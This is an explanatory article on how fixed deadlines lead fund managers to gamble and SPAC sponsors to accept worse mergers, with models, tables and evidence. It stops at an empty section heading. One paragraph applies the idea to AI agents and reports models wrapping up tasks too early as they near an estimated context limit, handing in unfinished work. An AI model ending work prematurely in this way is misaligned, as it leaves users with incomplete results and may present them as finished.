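# Deadline-driven risk-shifting by fund managers and SPAC sponsors, and what it suggests about AI agents with fixed deadlines

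## Fund rankings, SPAC deadlines and how managers are paid

Risk-shifting is when managers change how much risk they take with other people's money because of their own incentives, rather than for those people's benefit. Finance researchers have looked for it in two settings where a fixed date matters a lot. Investors and the financial press compare mutual funds by their calendar-year returns, so a manager who is behind at the end of September has three months to catch up. A special purpose acquisition company (SPAC) is a listed shell company that raises cash to merge with a private company by a set date. Its sponsor, the person or firm that sets it up, earns nothing if that date passes without a merger.

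Fund managers who are behind may gamble with their investors' savings, and SPAC sponsors who are running out of time may close a deal they would have turned down a year earlier. It is hard to establish whether they do, and researchers have argued about the fund managers for three decades. Developers now run AI agents under limits on time and spending, which raises a similar question about the agents. The suspicions about managers and sponsors both rest on how they are paid.

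### How a fund's rank turns into fees

A mutual fund pools the savings of many investors to buy shares or bonds. The company that runs the fund charges a fee in proportion to the assets it manages. For example, a 1% annual fee on a $1 billion fund comes to $10 million. Good returns raise the fee by making the assets worth more. New money also raises it, and investors send new money to funds that have recently beaten their rivals.

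Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024), in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, measured how much new money top-ranked funds attract. They sorted US equity funds from 1999 to 2022 by calendar-year return into twenty groups within each investment style, such as large-company value or small-company growth. They then measured how much money investors added or withdrew over the next year, excluding investment returns. Funds in the top 5% grew by nearly 12% from this new money. For the $1 billion fund, that means nearly $120 million in new assets and about $1.2 million more in fees each year for as long as the money stays.

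The extra inflow goes mostly to the top fifth of funds. Below that, flows depend less on rank, so a fund that falls from the middle of the rankings to the bottom loses less money than one that climbs from the middle to the top gains. *How Investors Interpret Past Fund Returns* suggests that investors react less to bad returns because funds drop strategies that failed, which makes a bad return a weaker guide to the future than a good one.

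Economists call such a reward a convex payoff. It rises more with success than it falls with failure, so added risk raises its expected value. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a top rank brings in new money equal to 12% of the fund, a bottom rank drives out 4%, and a middle rank changes nothing. A manager in the middle who plays safe can expect no inflow. A gamble with equal chances of finishing at the top or the bottom brings in 4% on average, even if it does nothing for the investors already in the fund.

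The contest for this money is called the fund tournament. Its ranking period, the fixed span over which investors compare funds, is usually the calendar year. Chen and colleagues end each contest in December because the flow curve is most convex when researchers rank funds at year-end. Partway through the year, some managers are leading and others are trailing. Managers may care about more than fees, since a star manager can win promotion and draw investors to their company's other funds.

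The value of a high rank varies, though. The 2019 revision of *Changes in Mutual Fund Flows and Managerial Incentives* (2010) found that flows became less sensitive to high performance after 2000, and that top funds attract less money in years when the average fund does well or when returns lie close together. Studies of fund risk in the 1980s and in the 2010s may therefore cover managers with rather different incentives. *The Flow-Performance Relationship Around the World* (2011) compared 28 countries and found that the curve differs markedly between them, with investors in more developed countries selling losers more and buying winners less. Critics also argue that expressing flows as a percentage of each fund's size can make the curve look convex when it isn't.

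### A SPAC with $100 million in trust

SPAC listings rose from 59 in 2019 to 613 in 2021, then fell to 31 in 2023, according to *Special Purpose Acquisition Companies, Shell Companies, and Projections* (2024), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule that tightened disclosure. They have since recovered, and SPACs made up 63% of US initial public offerings (IPOs, first sales of shares to the public) in 2025, according to *Clauses with Claws* (Leal, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

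A hypothetical SPAC that raises $100 million shows how the arrangement works. Its terms follow the descriptions in SEC guidance and in *SPACs* (Gahng, Ritter and Zhang, 2023), a study of 1,071 SPAC listings from 2010 to 2021.

At the IPO the company sells 10 million units at $10 each. A unit holds one share and, in this example, half a warrant. A whole warrant lets its owner buy a share at $11.50 for up to five years after a merger. The $100 million goes into a trust, where it earns interest and the sponsor cannot spend it.

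The sponsor's main reward is the promote, 2.5 million shares that it buys for a token $25,000. These shares make up 20% of the new total of 12.5 million. The sponsor typically gets no salary. It puts some real money at risk, mostly by buying extra warrants privately. Gahng and colleagues find that this investment averages 3.5% of what the SPAC raises. In this example, that is $3.5 million, which pays for the search and the first part of the underwriters' fee.

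The underwriters, the banks that sell the units, charge 5.5% but collect only 2% ($2 million) at the IPO. They get the other $3.5 million only if a merger closes, so the banks, which often later advise on the merger, have their own reason to want one.

SPACs usually set a deadline of 18 to 24 months to find a company and merge with it, and stock exchange rules generally cap the period at three years. A SPAC that hasn't merged by its liquidation deadline must return its cash unless it obtains an extension, which often requires shareholder approval. Gahng and colleagues argue that the deadline exists to protect investors from having their money tied up indefinitely, but that it also gives a sponsor who hasn't found a good merger a motive to propose a bad one.

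When the sponsor proposes a merger, each shareholder separately decides how to vote and whether to redeem, which means taking back $10 plus interest for each share. The vote is a weak check because shareholders can vote for the merger and still redeem, and they keep their warrants either way. Leal and colleagues point out that the warrants expire worthless without a merger, so an investor who doesn't want shares in the new company can still gain from voting for the merger.

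Redemption is a stronger check, because a company that agrees to merge with a SPAC normally requires a minimum amount of cash. But *A Sober Look at SPACs* (Klausner, Ohlrogge and Ruan, 2021) found that such companies frequently waive this condition, and that a SPAC with very little cash left can still complete a merger. *Perverse incentives of special purpose acquisition companies* (Dimitrova, 2017) describes the stricter rules of the 2000s, when a merger failed if more than a set share of investors, typically 20%, asked for their money back. Those SPACs had 18 months to announce a deal and six more to complete it, and they had to spend at least 80% of their net assets on it.

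Redemptions also change what the remaining shares are worth. If holders of half the public shares redeem, $50 million leaves the trust, but the sponsor keeps all 2.5 million promote shares, which now make up a third of the total and not a fifth. *Net Cash Per Share*, an essay on SPAC disclosure, gives a formula for the effect:

Net cash per share = (cash − expenses − value of warrants) ÷ all shares, including the sponsor's

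Subtracting $5 million for the public warrants (5 million at $1 each) and the $3.5 million deferred fee leaves the imaginary SPAC with $91.5 million for 12.5 million shares before redemptions, or $7.32 a share. After redemptions, it has $41.5 million for 7.5 million shares, or $5.53 a share. The merger agreement will still value each share at $10. Klausner and colleagues found a similar median, $5.70 a share, among the 47 SPACs that merged between January 2019 and June 2020, even after private investors had put in new money to replace some of what shareholders withdrew. Unless the merger itself creates enough value to make up the shortfall from $10, the shareholders who stay in will bear most of it.

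### Good merger, bad merger, no merger

Three parties now have money at stake. The sponsor has spent $3.5 million and holds 2.5 million shares and about 3.5 million warrants, bought at $1 apiece. An early investor bought a unit at the IPO for $10 and will redeem the share and keep the half-warrant. A later shareholder bought one share for $10 after the news of the merger and will keep it. The figures in the table are based on an assumed share price of $15 one year after a good merger and $5 one year after a bad one. They leave out interest and value a warrant only at what its owner would gain by using it that day.

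| | Good merger ($15 a share) | Bad merger ($5 a share) | No merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor (paid $3.5 million) | about $50 million | $12.5 million | nothing |
| Early investor (paid $10) | $11.75 | $10 | $10 |
| Later shareholder (paid $10) | $15 | $5 | $10 |

The last two columns show the conflict. A later shareholder would much rather get the cash back than hold shares worth half as much in a poor company. The sponsor makes $9 million on that same company but loses $3.5 million if there is no deal. The sponsor profits at any share price above $1.40. Near the deadline, the $3.5 million is already gone whatever happens, so any share price above zero is better for the sponsor than liquidation.

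The sponsor would still much prefer the good merger. If it turns down a bad target with a year and a half left, it still has a chance at the $50 million, but with a month left it may have no such chance. The deadline, and not just the pay, could therefore affect its choice.

Actual returns have followed the same pattern. Gahng and colleagues estimated that sponsors gained $51 million on average over about two and a half years. Investors who bought at the IPO and sold or redeemed before the merger earned 23.9% a year on average, and 2% a year even when the SPAC liquidated. Those who bought on the first day of trading after the merger lost 11.3% in a year, while the market rose 19.4%. The 11.3% figure somewhat overstates the losses, since most shareholders had already redeemed their shares in the worst deals. Weighted by the public money left in, the loss was 3.0%. The sample also draws heavily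 on the boom years, and Gahng and colleagues expected both sponsors and early investors to do worse afterwards.

On average, sponsors gave up 17% of the promote, and more when redemptions were high, so the $12.5 million in the table would often be smaller in practice. Some put in more of their own money to rescue a deal, and a few lost money by doing so. Still, in Klausner and colleagues' sample, sponsors of SPACs whose shares trailed the Nasdaq index by 30% or more made an average profit of $5 million, after allowing for the index's rise.

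This gap has led to litigation. Skadden's *Court of Chancery Issues SPAC-Related Decision of First Impression* (2022) describes a Delaware ruling on a SPAC that merged with the health-care cost firm MultiPlan. The sponsor's stake was worth $356 million on the day the merger closed. The court found it "reasonably conceivable" that the person who controlled the SPAC had a conflict of interest with its public shareholders, and applied its most demanding standard of review. The ruling let the case go forward without deciding whether the merger was unfair.

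### Riskier portfolios and worse deals

Risk-shifting takes a different form in each industry. A fund manager can do it by choosing a riskier portfolio, with fewer and larger bets or more volatile shares. This widens the spread of possible results without necessarily lowering the average return. The manager gets a better chance of a high rank, while investors bear a risk they did not ask for. Researchers can look for this by comparing the volatility of a fund's returns before and after the middle of the year.

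A SPAC sponsor nearing its deadline can shift risk onto shareholders by accepting a worse deal. The relevant measure is the sponsor's acceptance threshold, the lowest quality of deal it will accept at a given moment. Shareholders who stay in take on more risk, because they swap a certain $10 for a stake in an operating business, but the greater harm is that the stake may be worth less than $10 on average. Volatility is a poor test of that harm, so researchers look at how the share price reacts to news of the merger and how the merged company performs later. Evidence that fund managers take more risk in the autumn would not show that sponsors lower their standards, or vice versa.

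An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that works through a task in many steps, such as searching for information, writing code or making purchases. A fixed-term agent's task or authority ends at a set time, step count or spending limit. It has no promote to lose and no fund investors to attract, but its behavior may still change near the end. The AI company Anthropic has reported that some models show "context anxiety", meaning they wrap up work too early as they approach what they estimate is the limit on how much text they can handle. *Lost in Context*, a 2026 conference paper, traced this partly to models' poor estimates of how much text a task will need. Handing in unfinished work looks more like a sponsor's hurried merger than a fund manager's gamble, though the cause is very different, since the sponsor hurries to keep its stake from falling to zero.

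## Theory: why a deadline can change how much risk an agent takes

A trailing fund manager and a SPAC sponsor face different problems as time runs out. The manager has a target, such as a place in the top fifth by December, and decides how much risk to take to reach it, which economists model as gambling toward a goal. The sponsor sees possible mergers one after another and decides which to accept, which economists model as a search. In each model, a deadline worsens behavior only under certain assumptions, and those assumptions differ between the two.

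### Five points behind with three months left

Suppose a fund is 5 percentage points behind the rank its manager wants, with three months to go. Over those months, its return relative to its rivals follows a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 5 points. The gap is one standard deviation, so the manager has about a 16% chance of closing it. If the manager doubles the standard deviation to 10 points, the same gap is half a standard deviation, and the chance of closing it rises to 31%.

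The extra risk also exposes investors to larger shortfalls. The chance that the fund finishes at least 15 points behind rises from 2% to 16%. A manager who cares only about catching up will ignore that increase.

The time left affects how much risk a manager needs to take to catch up, because the standard deviation of a portfolio's returns grows with the square root of time. If it is 5 points over three months, it is only 2.9 points over one month. A manager who is still 5 points behind at the end of November therefore has a 4% chance of catching up with the same portfolio. To raise the chance back to 16%, the manager needs a portfolio 1.7 times as volatile.

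### The best gamble for a fixed target

The manager in that example makes one choice and waits. Kulldorff (*Optimal Control of Favorable Games with a Time Limit*, 1993) and Sid Browne (1999) solved a harder problem, in which an investor can trade continuously and wants only to maximize the chance of reaching a target by a deadline.

The investor has wealth x and wants b by time T. They can hold cash, which earns no interest here, or a stock with volatility σ and a positive expected return, and they can borrow freely. Write z = x/b for the fraction of the target already in hand. At time t the investor should hold this multiple of their wealth in the stock:

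Risky share = φ(Φ⁻¹(z)) ÷ (zσ√(T−t))

Here Φ⁻¹(z) is the point on the standard bell curve with a fraction z of the area to its left, and φ is the height of the curve at that point. For an investor 90% of the way to the goal, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the height is 0.1755. With volatility of 20% a year and six months left, the share of wealth in the stock is 0.1755 ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.707), or about 1.4, so the investor has to borrow. If they are still at 90% with one month left, the share is 3.4.

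| Fraction of target in hand | 12 months left | 6 months left | 1 month left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 5.6 | 13.8 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Browne explains why the stock's expected return doesn't appear in the formula. The strategy copies a digital option, a bet that pays a fixed sum if the stock finishes above a set level and nothing otherwise. An investor with $90 who wants $100 is in effect buying 100 of these bets, each costing 90 cents and paying $1 if it wins. In standard option pricing, neither the price of such a bet nor the trades that copy it depend on the stock's expected return.

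The strategy leaves the investor with either the full $100 or nothing. If the stock's expected return is 6% a year, the investor with six months left succeeds 93% of the time and loses everything the other 7%. Someone who keeps half their wealth in the stock has about an 18% chance of reaching $100 in that time, but can't be wiped out. The time limit makes the all-or-nothing strategy attractive, because without a deadline the cautious investor would be certain to reach $100 eventually, after about four years on average.

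At a given fraction of the target, the investor takes the same total gamble however much time remains. The size of that gamble is the risky share multiplied by σ√(T−t), which is roughly the spread of the risky asset's outcomes over the remaining time. At 90% of the target, it is always 19.5% of wealth. With a shorter deadline, the investor takes the same gamble in fewer days, so a researcher would measure higher weekly volatility in the portfolio.

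All this assumes that the odds favor the investor. In games where they don't, such as roulette, *Controlling a Process to a Goal in Finite Time* (1989) showed that bold play, meaning large stakes, gives the best chance of reaching a goal within a time limit. But bold play is also best in these games without a time limit, because each extra bet loses money on average. A manager whose bets lose money on average after trading costs is in a similar position, and would have a reason to gamble boldly in March as well as November.

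The formula describes the extreme case of someone who cares only about reaching the target. Real fund managers couldn't follow it exactly. Mutual funds face limits on borrowing, and few managers would see losing everything as no worse than missing their target by a point.

### Two funds and one prize

In a fund tournament, each manager is trying to beat another manager, who can also change strategy. Before building their own model, Chen and colleagues set out the simplest version, in which two funds compete for a single prize that goes to whichever finishes ahead. The managers have equal ability, and the funds' returns are independent. Each manager picks a level of risk between zero and some maximum. Taking more risk carries no penalty and doesn't change the average return.

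Take a gap of 5 points again, and let the maximum standard deviation be 10. The table gives the trailing manager's chance of winning.

| | Trailing manager takes no risk | Trailing manager takes maximum risk |
|---|---|---|
| Leading manager takes no risk | 0% | 31% |
| Leading manager takes maximum risk | 31% | 36% |

Whatever the other does, the trailing manager does better by gambling and the leader does better by playing safe. So the game ends with one safe fund, one risky fund and a 31% chance that the trailing manager wins. Chen and colleagues prove that these strategies are best for any returns that are symmetric and have a single peak. They also show that without a cap on risk, the trailing manager can take so much risk that the contest becomes a coin toss and the leader's choice makes no difference.

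*Mutual Fund Tournament*, by Goriaev, Palomino and Prat, found that a trailing manager has reason to raise risk in the last part of the year. Chen and colleagues credit Bronars (1987) with the original observation. Most tests of fund tournaments rely on this idea, but it is fragile. In Chen and colleagues' model, when there are three or more funds, every manager takes maximum risk from the start, and only a leader who is far enough ahead reduces it.

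The result can also reverse if both managers must choose between the same two assets. Hallahan and Faff's *Tournament Behavior in Australian Superannuation Funds* summarizes a 2003 model by Taylor in which trailing managers gamble when competing against a passive benchmark, but leading managers gamble when competing against an active rival.

The difference arises because the leader can win by copying the trailing manager. If both hold the stock, or both hold cash, the gap between them doesn't change. The trailing manager therefore has to choose differently from the leader, who has to guess that choice in order to match it. Either manager could exploit a predictable rival, so both choose at random, with carefully set odds.

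Suppose the stock has a 38% chance of rising by more than 5 points and a 24% chance of falling by more than 5. The trailing manager would most like to be the only one holding it. The leader knows this and holds the stock 61% of the time, while the trailing manager holds it 39% of the time, so the leader's portfolio is riskier on average.

### Why leading managers might hold the riskier portfolio

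In *Difference in Interim Performance and Risk Taking with Short-Sale Constraints*, Basak and Makarov (2010) reach a similar conclusion without a guessing game between managers. They model an industry of many managers, each too small to affect the average return. The new money a fund attracts is a convex function of the gap between its return and the industry's, so each manager wants that gap to be as volatile as possible. Managers can hold a stock or a riskless bond, but they can't borrow or sell short (bet on a fall by selling borrowed shares).

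A fund's volatility differs from the volatility of its gap to the industry. If half the industry's money is in the stock, a manager who holds only bonds is making a large bet that the stock will do badly, and the fund's rank may change a lot even though its value barely moves.

Suppose every fund started the year with $100, and by midyear their values are spread evenly between $90 and $110. In equilibrium, about half the industry's money is in the stock, so a 1% move in the stock changes the average fund's value by about 50 cents.

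- A $110 fund holding only the stock moves by $1.10, which is 60 cents more than the average fund. Holding only bonds, it would differ by 50 cents. Its manager picks the stock.
- A $90 fund holding only the stock moves by 90 cents, or 40 cents more than average. With bonds it would differ by 50 cents, so its manager picks bonds.

The general rule is to hold the stock if the fund's mid-year value is at least twice the industry's stock share multiplied by the average fund's value. In this example, that threshold is $100.45, and 48% of managers are above it. Leading managers therefore have volatile funds and trailing managers have safe ones, which is the opposite of the result in the two-fund game.

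The ban on short selling matters because without it, trailing managers could set themselves apart by betting against the stock, which would make their funds volatile too. Basak and Makarov cite a finding that 70% of US mutual funds have policies against short selling. When Basak and Makarov drop the ban from their model, leading managers still take more risk, provided the convexity of flows outweighs their caution. More cautious managers may take the same risk whatever their mid-year performance, or less risk as it improves.

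The result holds only if managers are not too cautious. Economists measure caution with a coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is zero for someone indifferent to risk, and Basak and Makarov treat an average of about three as realistic. If the curve relating flows to performance is smooth, the result holds only for managers with a coefficient below 1.2. More cautious managers hold nearly the same portfolio whether they are ahead or behind. If flows stay flat until a fund beats the average by 10 points and then rise steeply, the cutoff is five, and most managers would behave as the model predicts. Whether the result applies to most managers therefore depends on the exact shape of the flow curve, which differs between countries and has changed over time.

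Under these models, evidence that leading managers take more risk late in the year than trailing ones would not rule out a tournament. But a theory consistent with either pattern is hard to refute unless researchers specify in advance how many rivals managers watch, what managers can trade and how cautious they are.

### Option-like fees without an end date

Hedge fund managers usually charge a fee on assets and take a share of profits, often 20%. Under a high-water mark, they collect that share only when the fund rises above its previous peak. This resembles an option, because the manager shares in gains above the peak but does not directly pay for losses.

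A manager who has one year left and is indifferent to risk would want the biggest bet available. In a $100 million fund at its peak, a bet with equal chances of gaining or losing $10 million brings an expected fee of $1 million, while one with equal chances of gaining or losing $50 million brings $5 million.

Panageas and Westerfield (2009), in *High-water marks*, studied a contract with no fixed end. They found that even a manager who is indifferent to risk keeps a constant fraction of the fund in a diversified risky portfolio and the rest in a safe asset. A gamble for this year's fee puts later years' fees at stake, because after losing $50 million, the fund in the example would have to double before the manager earned another performance fee. Panageas and Westerfield conclude that option-like pay leads to risk-seeking only when combined with a finite horizon.

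This raises a doubt about mutual funds, because a manager's career usually continues after the ranking period ends in December. A manager who finishes near the bottom loses some assets and perhaps some of their employer's confidence, but the rankings start again in January. A SPAC's liquidation deadline is much closer to a true end date, because the promote becomes worthless at liquidation.

### A sponsor with four chances left

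The next example is a SPAC sponsor with four periods left before its deadline. One target arrives in each period and disappears if the sponsor turns it down. For every $100 in trust, a merger is equally likely to be worth any amount from $50 to $150 to shareholders. The sponsor can see that value, and it gets 20% of the merged company if there is a deal and nothing otherwise. For now, shareholders can't redeem their shares.

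The sponsor sets its acceptance thresholds by working backward from the last period. In that period it accepts any target, because even the worst one leaves a company worth $50 and a stake worth $10. Before seeing the last target, it expects a company worth $100 on average, so with two periods left it accepts only a merger that leaves a company worth more than $100, meaning one that adds some value.

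Half of all targets pass that test, and they are worth $125 on average. When a target fails, the sponsor waits and expects $100. The average of the two is $112.50, so with three periods left the sponsor insists on a gain of more than $12.50.

Shareholders would make the same calculation, except that in the last period they would take back their $100 rather than accept any target worth less than the trust.

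| Periods left | Sponsor accepts a gain above | Shareholders would want a gain above | Average gain on deals the sponsor accepts | Average gain if shareholders chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19.5 | 24.2 | 34.8 | 37.1 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 19.5 | 31.3 | 34.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 12.5 | 25.0 | 31.3 |
| 1 | −50 | 0 | 0 | 25.0 |

The shareholders' own threshold also falls as time runs out, because fewer targets are left to wait for. Even if shareholders had full control, the average gain on completed deals would drop from 37.1 to 25.0. So late mergers can be worse than early ones without sponsors having acted against shareholders. The signs of conflict are the gap between the sponsor's threshold and the shareholders', which widens from about 5 points to 50, and deals worth less than the cash in trust. About 22% of the sponsors in this example reach the last period, and half of those close a deal that leaves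 shareholders worse off than liquidation would have.

Sponsor control lowers shareholders' expected gain per $100 from $27.50 to $24.20, a loss of $3.30. They would lose the same amount if they kept control but had only three periods to search.

The size of the promote does not affect the sponsor's thresholds. A sponsor with 5% of the merged company would set the same thresholds as one with 20%, because a smaller stake reduces the rewards for accepting and for waiting by the same proportion. The sponsor is willing to accept a bad merger because its stake would be worth something in that merger and nothing in a liquidation. A sponsor paid only out of value above $100 would have no reason to accept a loss-making target.

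Whether the sponsor can return to rejected targets also matters. Lee and Li, in *Sequential Search with Adaptive Intensity*, compare a searcher who can return to earlier finds with one who can't. The first keeps the same stopping threshold until the deadline, while the second's threshold falls steadily. If the sponsor in the example could freely go back, it would look at all four targets and take the best, for an average gain of $30. Every merger would then close at the last minute, and only one in sixteen would lose money. Real targets fall between these cases, since a private company that a SPAC turned down may have found another buyer months later or may still be available.

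### When investors themselves want standards to fall

The example takes the deadline and the sponsor's pay as given. *In Search of a Unicorn* (Feng, Luo and Michaeli, 2023) studies what contract investors would write if they could design both. The searcher in the model could be a SPAC sponsor, a venture capitalist or a company's head of technology. Targets arrive at random, and only the searcher sees when one arrives and how good it is. The investors pay for every day of the search.

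If the investors could see everything, they would set one high threshold and search for as long as it took to find a target that met it. They can't, so they have to reward the searcher more for better targets to get an honest report. That reward tempts a searcher who finds a decent target to hide it and keep looking for a better one while the investors pay for the search. The searcher may therefore wait too long, whereas the sponsor in the four-period example acted too hastily.

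The best contract deals with this by giving the searcher a budget that runs down over time. If it runs out before the searcher reports an acceptable target, the search ends and the searcher earns nothing. This threat gives the searcher a reason to report honestly, but the investors also get nothing from a failed search. To improve the odds of a deal, the investors keep the acceptance threshold below the full-information level throughout and lower it further as the budget shrinks. When the budget has nearly run out, they accept whatever target turns up next.

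Feng and colleagues simulated 1,000 searches for each of several sets of assumptions. In the simulations, more expensive searches called for shorter deadlines, and searchers with shorter deadlines ended up with worse targets. In the baseline, the contract allowed up to 272 units of time, and 36% of searches ended in an investment. When the cost of searching was 18% higher, the time allowed fell to 119 units, the share ending in an investment fell to 29%, and the average quality of the chosen targets fell from 3.7 to 3.0.

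The model offers an innocent explanation for falling standards, which is that investors may have agreed to them at the start to keep the search short. But it doesn't explain the deals that cause most concern, because in the model even the worst target is better for investors than ending the search with nothing. A SPAC's shareholders have $10 a share waiting in trust, and many real targets have turned out to be worth less than that. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that if some targets were bad enough, the best contract might rule them out even at the end. Pay also differs, since their formula gives the searcher about 56% of each extra dollar of output in the baseline case, while a SPAC sponsor typically holds 20% of the shares whatever the quality of the deal.

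### How redemptions change the sponsor's choice

SPAC shareholders who expect a bad deal can redeem their shares for cash. *A Dynamic Delegated Investment Model of SPACs* (Luo and Sun, 2022) adds that right to a model of search with a fixed deadline. Targets are either good or bad, and the average one loses money. The sponsor always knows which kind it has found, but a single investor, representing all the shareholders, finds out only some of the time. The sponsor can propose only one deal, and if the investor redeems, the deal fails and the sponsor gets nothing.

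The SPAC's life has two stages. Early on, the sponsor proposes only good deals, because the chance of finding one later is worth more than proposing a bad one now. The investor knows this and always stays invested. As the deadline approaches, the value of waiting shrinks until proposing a bad deal is just as attractive. From then on, the sponsor proposes every good target and some of the bad ones.

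An investor who has learned nothing about the deal then begins to redeem, rarely at first but almost always by the deadline. The growing risk of redemption stops the sponsor from proposing every bad target it finds. As a result, the share of bad deals among the sponsor's proposals jumps when the late stage begins and then holds steady, while redemptions keep rising.

Less obviously, redemption also leads the sponsor to propose bad deals sooner. An investor who can't tell good deals from bad ones will redeem from both, so even a good deal may fail next month. That gives the sponsor less reason to wait for one.

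An example with invented numbers, based on Luo and Sun's equations, shows how much this can matter. Suppose a SPAC has 24 months to merge, its sponsor finds a target every two months on average, and 30% of targets are good. For each $100 invested, a good merger gives the investor $120 and the sponsor $30, and a bad one gives them $60 and $15. In the late stage, the sponsor proposes about a fifth of the bad targets it finds, so about a third of its proposals are bad.

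| | Investor learns a deal's quality half the time | Investor learns it a tenth of the time |
|---|---|---|
| With redemption: when bad proposals begin | 2.7 months before the deadline | 11.4 months before |
| With redemption: investor's expected gain | $19.30 | $17.20 |
| Without redemption: when bad proposals begin | 2.9 months before | 2.9 months before |
| Without redemption: investor's expected gain | $18.40 | $18.40 |

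A well-informed investor gains from the right to redeem. But Luo and Sun prove that an investor with poor enough information can be better off without it, even though the sponsor would then propose every target it found in the last three months. They suggest letting shareholders redeem only up to a certain point in the SPAC's life.

That proposal depends heavily on the assumption that redemption kills the deal, but real SPACs sometimes merge with very little cash left. Luo and Sun also modeled a case where the sponsor can still complete the deal for a smaller payoff, and report that their main results still hold. But taking away the right to redeem would also leave public shareholders with no protection in the months when sponsors are most tempted. In the example, the benefit is only $1.20 per $100 even when investors know very little.

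### The conditions each mechanism needs

A deadline leads to gambling for a target only if several things are true:

- **Much of the reward depends on one date.** If the manager will go on earning fees from the same fund for years, a large loss now costs them later income.
- **Falling further behind costs the manager little.** Drechsler (2014) found that hedge fund managers cut risk after losses if investors are quick to withdraw, if fees on assets are high or if the managers have poor alternatives elsewhere. Otherwise they gamble. *The economics of hedge funds* likewise describes a manager who is indifferent to risk but borrows less after bad results, to keep the fund alive.
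- **The manager can change risk quickly and cheaply.** A fund with tight limits on its holdings, or one that owns assets it can't easily sell, may have no way to gamble in November.
- **Rivals can't simply copy the gamble.** A leader who holds the same assets as the trailing manager keeps the lead.

A deadline makes a searcher accept deals that harm the people whose money it is under different conditions:

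- **The searcher gains from a bad deal and gets nothing without one.** If liquidation paid the sponsor as much as a poor merger, its standards would still fall over time, but it would have no reason to close a deal worth less than the trust.
- **Rejected targets are hard to get back.** Otherwise the searcher can wait until the end and choose the best of everything it has seen.
- **Few targets are still to come.** The number of remaining chances matters more than the number of months. A sponsor that sees ten serious targets a month can stay choosy until the final weeks, while one that sees a target every two months may already be on its last few with half a year to go.
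- **Shareholders can't reliably spot a bad deal or stop it.** If they always recognized one and their redemptions always killed it, the sponsor would gain nothing by proposing it.

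## Evidence from fund returns: do managers who are behind take more risk?

The two-fund game predicts that a trailing manager raises risk late in the year, while other models predict that leading managers end up with the riskier portfolios. Researchers have tested these predictions on fund returns since the 1990s and still disagree, mainly because a fund's volatility can change for reasons unrelated to its manager's intentions.

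### The winner-loser table

Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, carried out the test that most later studies copied or criticized. They took the monthly returns of 334 growth-oriented US funds between 1976 and 1991 and treated each calendar year as a separate contest. They split the funds at the median return for January to July, then calculated how much each fund's volatility changed:

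Risk adjustment ratio = standard deviation of monthly returns from August to December ÷ standard deviation from January to July

A fund whose returns had a standard deviation of 4% up to July and 5% afterward has a ratio of 1.25. Splitting the funds at the median ratio, and by whether they were ahead or behind in July, gives four groups. Each group would hold about 25% of the funds if managers ignored their rank. If trailing managers raised their risk, the group that was behind in July and above the median ratio would hold more than 25%.

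That share rose from 22.43% in 1980–82 to 31.22% in 1989–91, according to *On the Empirical Evidence of Mutual Fund Strategic Risk Taking* (Goriaev, Nijman and Werker, 2001). The rest of the 1989–91 table can be calculated from the 31.22% figure, because each row and column has to add up to half the funds.

| 1989–91 | Ratio below median | Ratio above median |
|---|---|---|
| Behind in July | 18.8% | 31.2% |
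| Ahead in July | 31.2% | 18.8% |

In those years, 62% of trailing funds had an above-median ratio, compared with 38% of leading funds. Over the whole of 1980–91, the share exceeded 25% by more than chance seemed to explain, but that result came mainly from the last six years. Brown and colleagues linked the trend to the growth of the industry and to investors paying more attention to performance.

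*Compensation Structures in the Mutual Fund Industry*, published in strategy+business, describes a typical bonus. A manager who finishes in the top quarter gets a full year's base salary, one in the next quarter gets half of that, and one below the median gets nothing. This payoff is convex too, though a manager could be fired for a bad enough loss.

A researcher can't tell from the winner-loser table which managers changed their behavior. Suppose every fund had a volatility of 15% up to July. Trailing funds could end the year 2 points more volatile than leading funds in several ways:

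| | Trailing funds after July | Leading funds after July |
|---|---|---|
| Trailing managers gamble | 17% | 15% |
| Leading managers play safe | 15% | 13% |
| Shares become more volatile, and trailing managers also gamble | 19% | 17% |
| Shares become calmer, and leading managers also play safe | 12% | 10% |

All four would put the trailing funds above the median ratio. Separate evidence is therefore needed to show that trailing managers raise risk outright, that they raise it relative to leading managers, and that leading managers lower it. The table can support only the relative claim, which is how Brown and colleagues worded their finding: trailing funds increase volatility "to a greater extent" than leading ones. In a 2011 draft, Chen and colleagues report that both groups in Brown and colleagues' study raised their risk. This is consistent with trailing managers raising risk outright,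 but a more volatile stock market would also have raised the risk of both groups.

### Daily returns give a different answer

If returns follow a bell curve, a standard deviation estimated from five monthly returns will typically be off by about a third. Using daily returns from the same five months, roughly 105 trading days, reduces the typical error to about 7%.

Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, used the daily returns of 230 US stock funds from 1985 to 1995. He got the same result as Brown and colleagues when he combined the daily returns into monthly ones, but the effect disappeared when he measured volatility from the daily returns. The funds and years were the same, so the difference had to come from how volatility was measured.

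Busse traced it to autocorrelation, which here means a correlation between one day's return and the next. Some autocorrelation arises because shares in small companies may not trade for hours, so their prices reflect today's news only tomorrow. If ρ is the correlation between neighboring days, and days further apart are unrelated, then for a month of 21 trading days:

Monthly variance = 21 × daily variance × (1 + 2ρ × 20/21)

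If a fund has a daily standard deviation of 1% all year and ρ is zero up to July, its monthly standard deviation over that period is 4.6%. If ρ then rises to 0.1, the monthly figure becomes 5.0%. The risk adjustment ratio is 1.09, although the fund's daily volatility hasn't changed and its manager may have done nothing. An investor who checks the fund monthly does face a wider spread of results, but that isn't evidence that the manager is gambling. The comparison between trailing and leading funds is biased when autocorrelation changes more in one group than in the other, which can happen if they hold different kinds of shares.

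Other researchers have disputed this explanation. Karoui and Meier (2015), in *Fund performance and subsequent risk*, note that Goriaev, Nijman and Werker (2005) found that the bias, in relative terms, was smaller in monthly returns than in daily ones. Assibey-Yeboah and Jiao (2016), in *Are There Tournaments In Mutual Funds?*, found that autocorrelation made no difference to their results. But they also found no tournament in monthly or daily returns over their main period, so they agree with Busse that the original effect is hard to reproduce, but not on the reason.

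### Hundreds of funds, few independent bets

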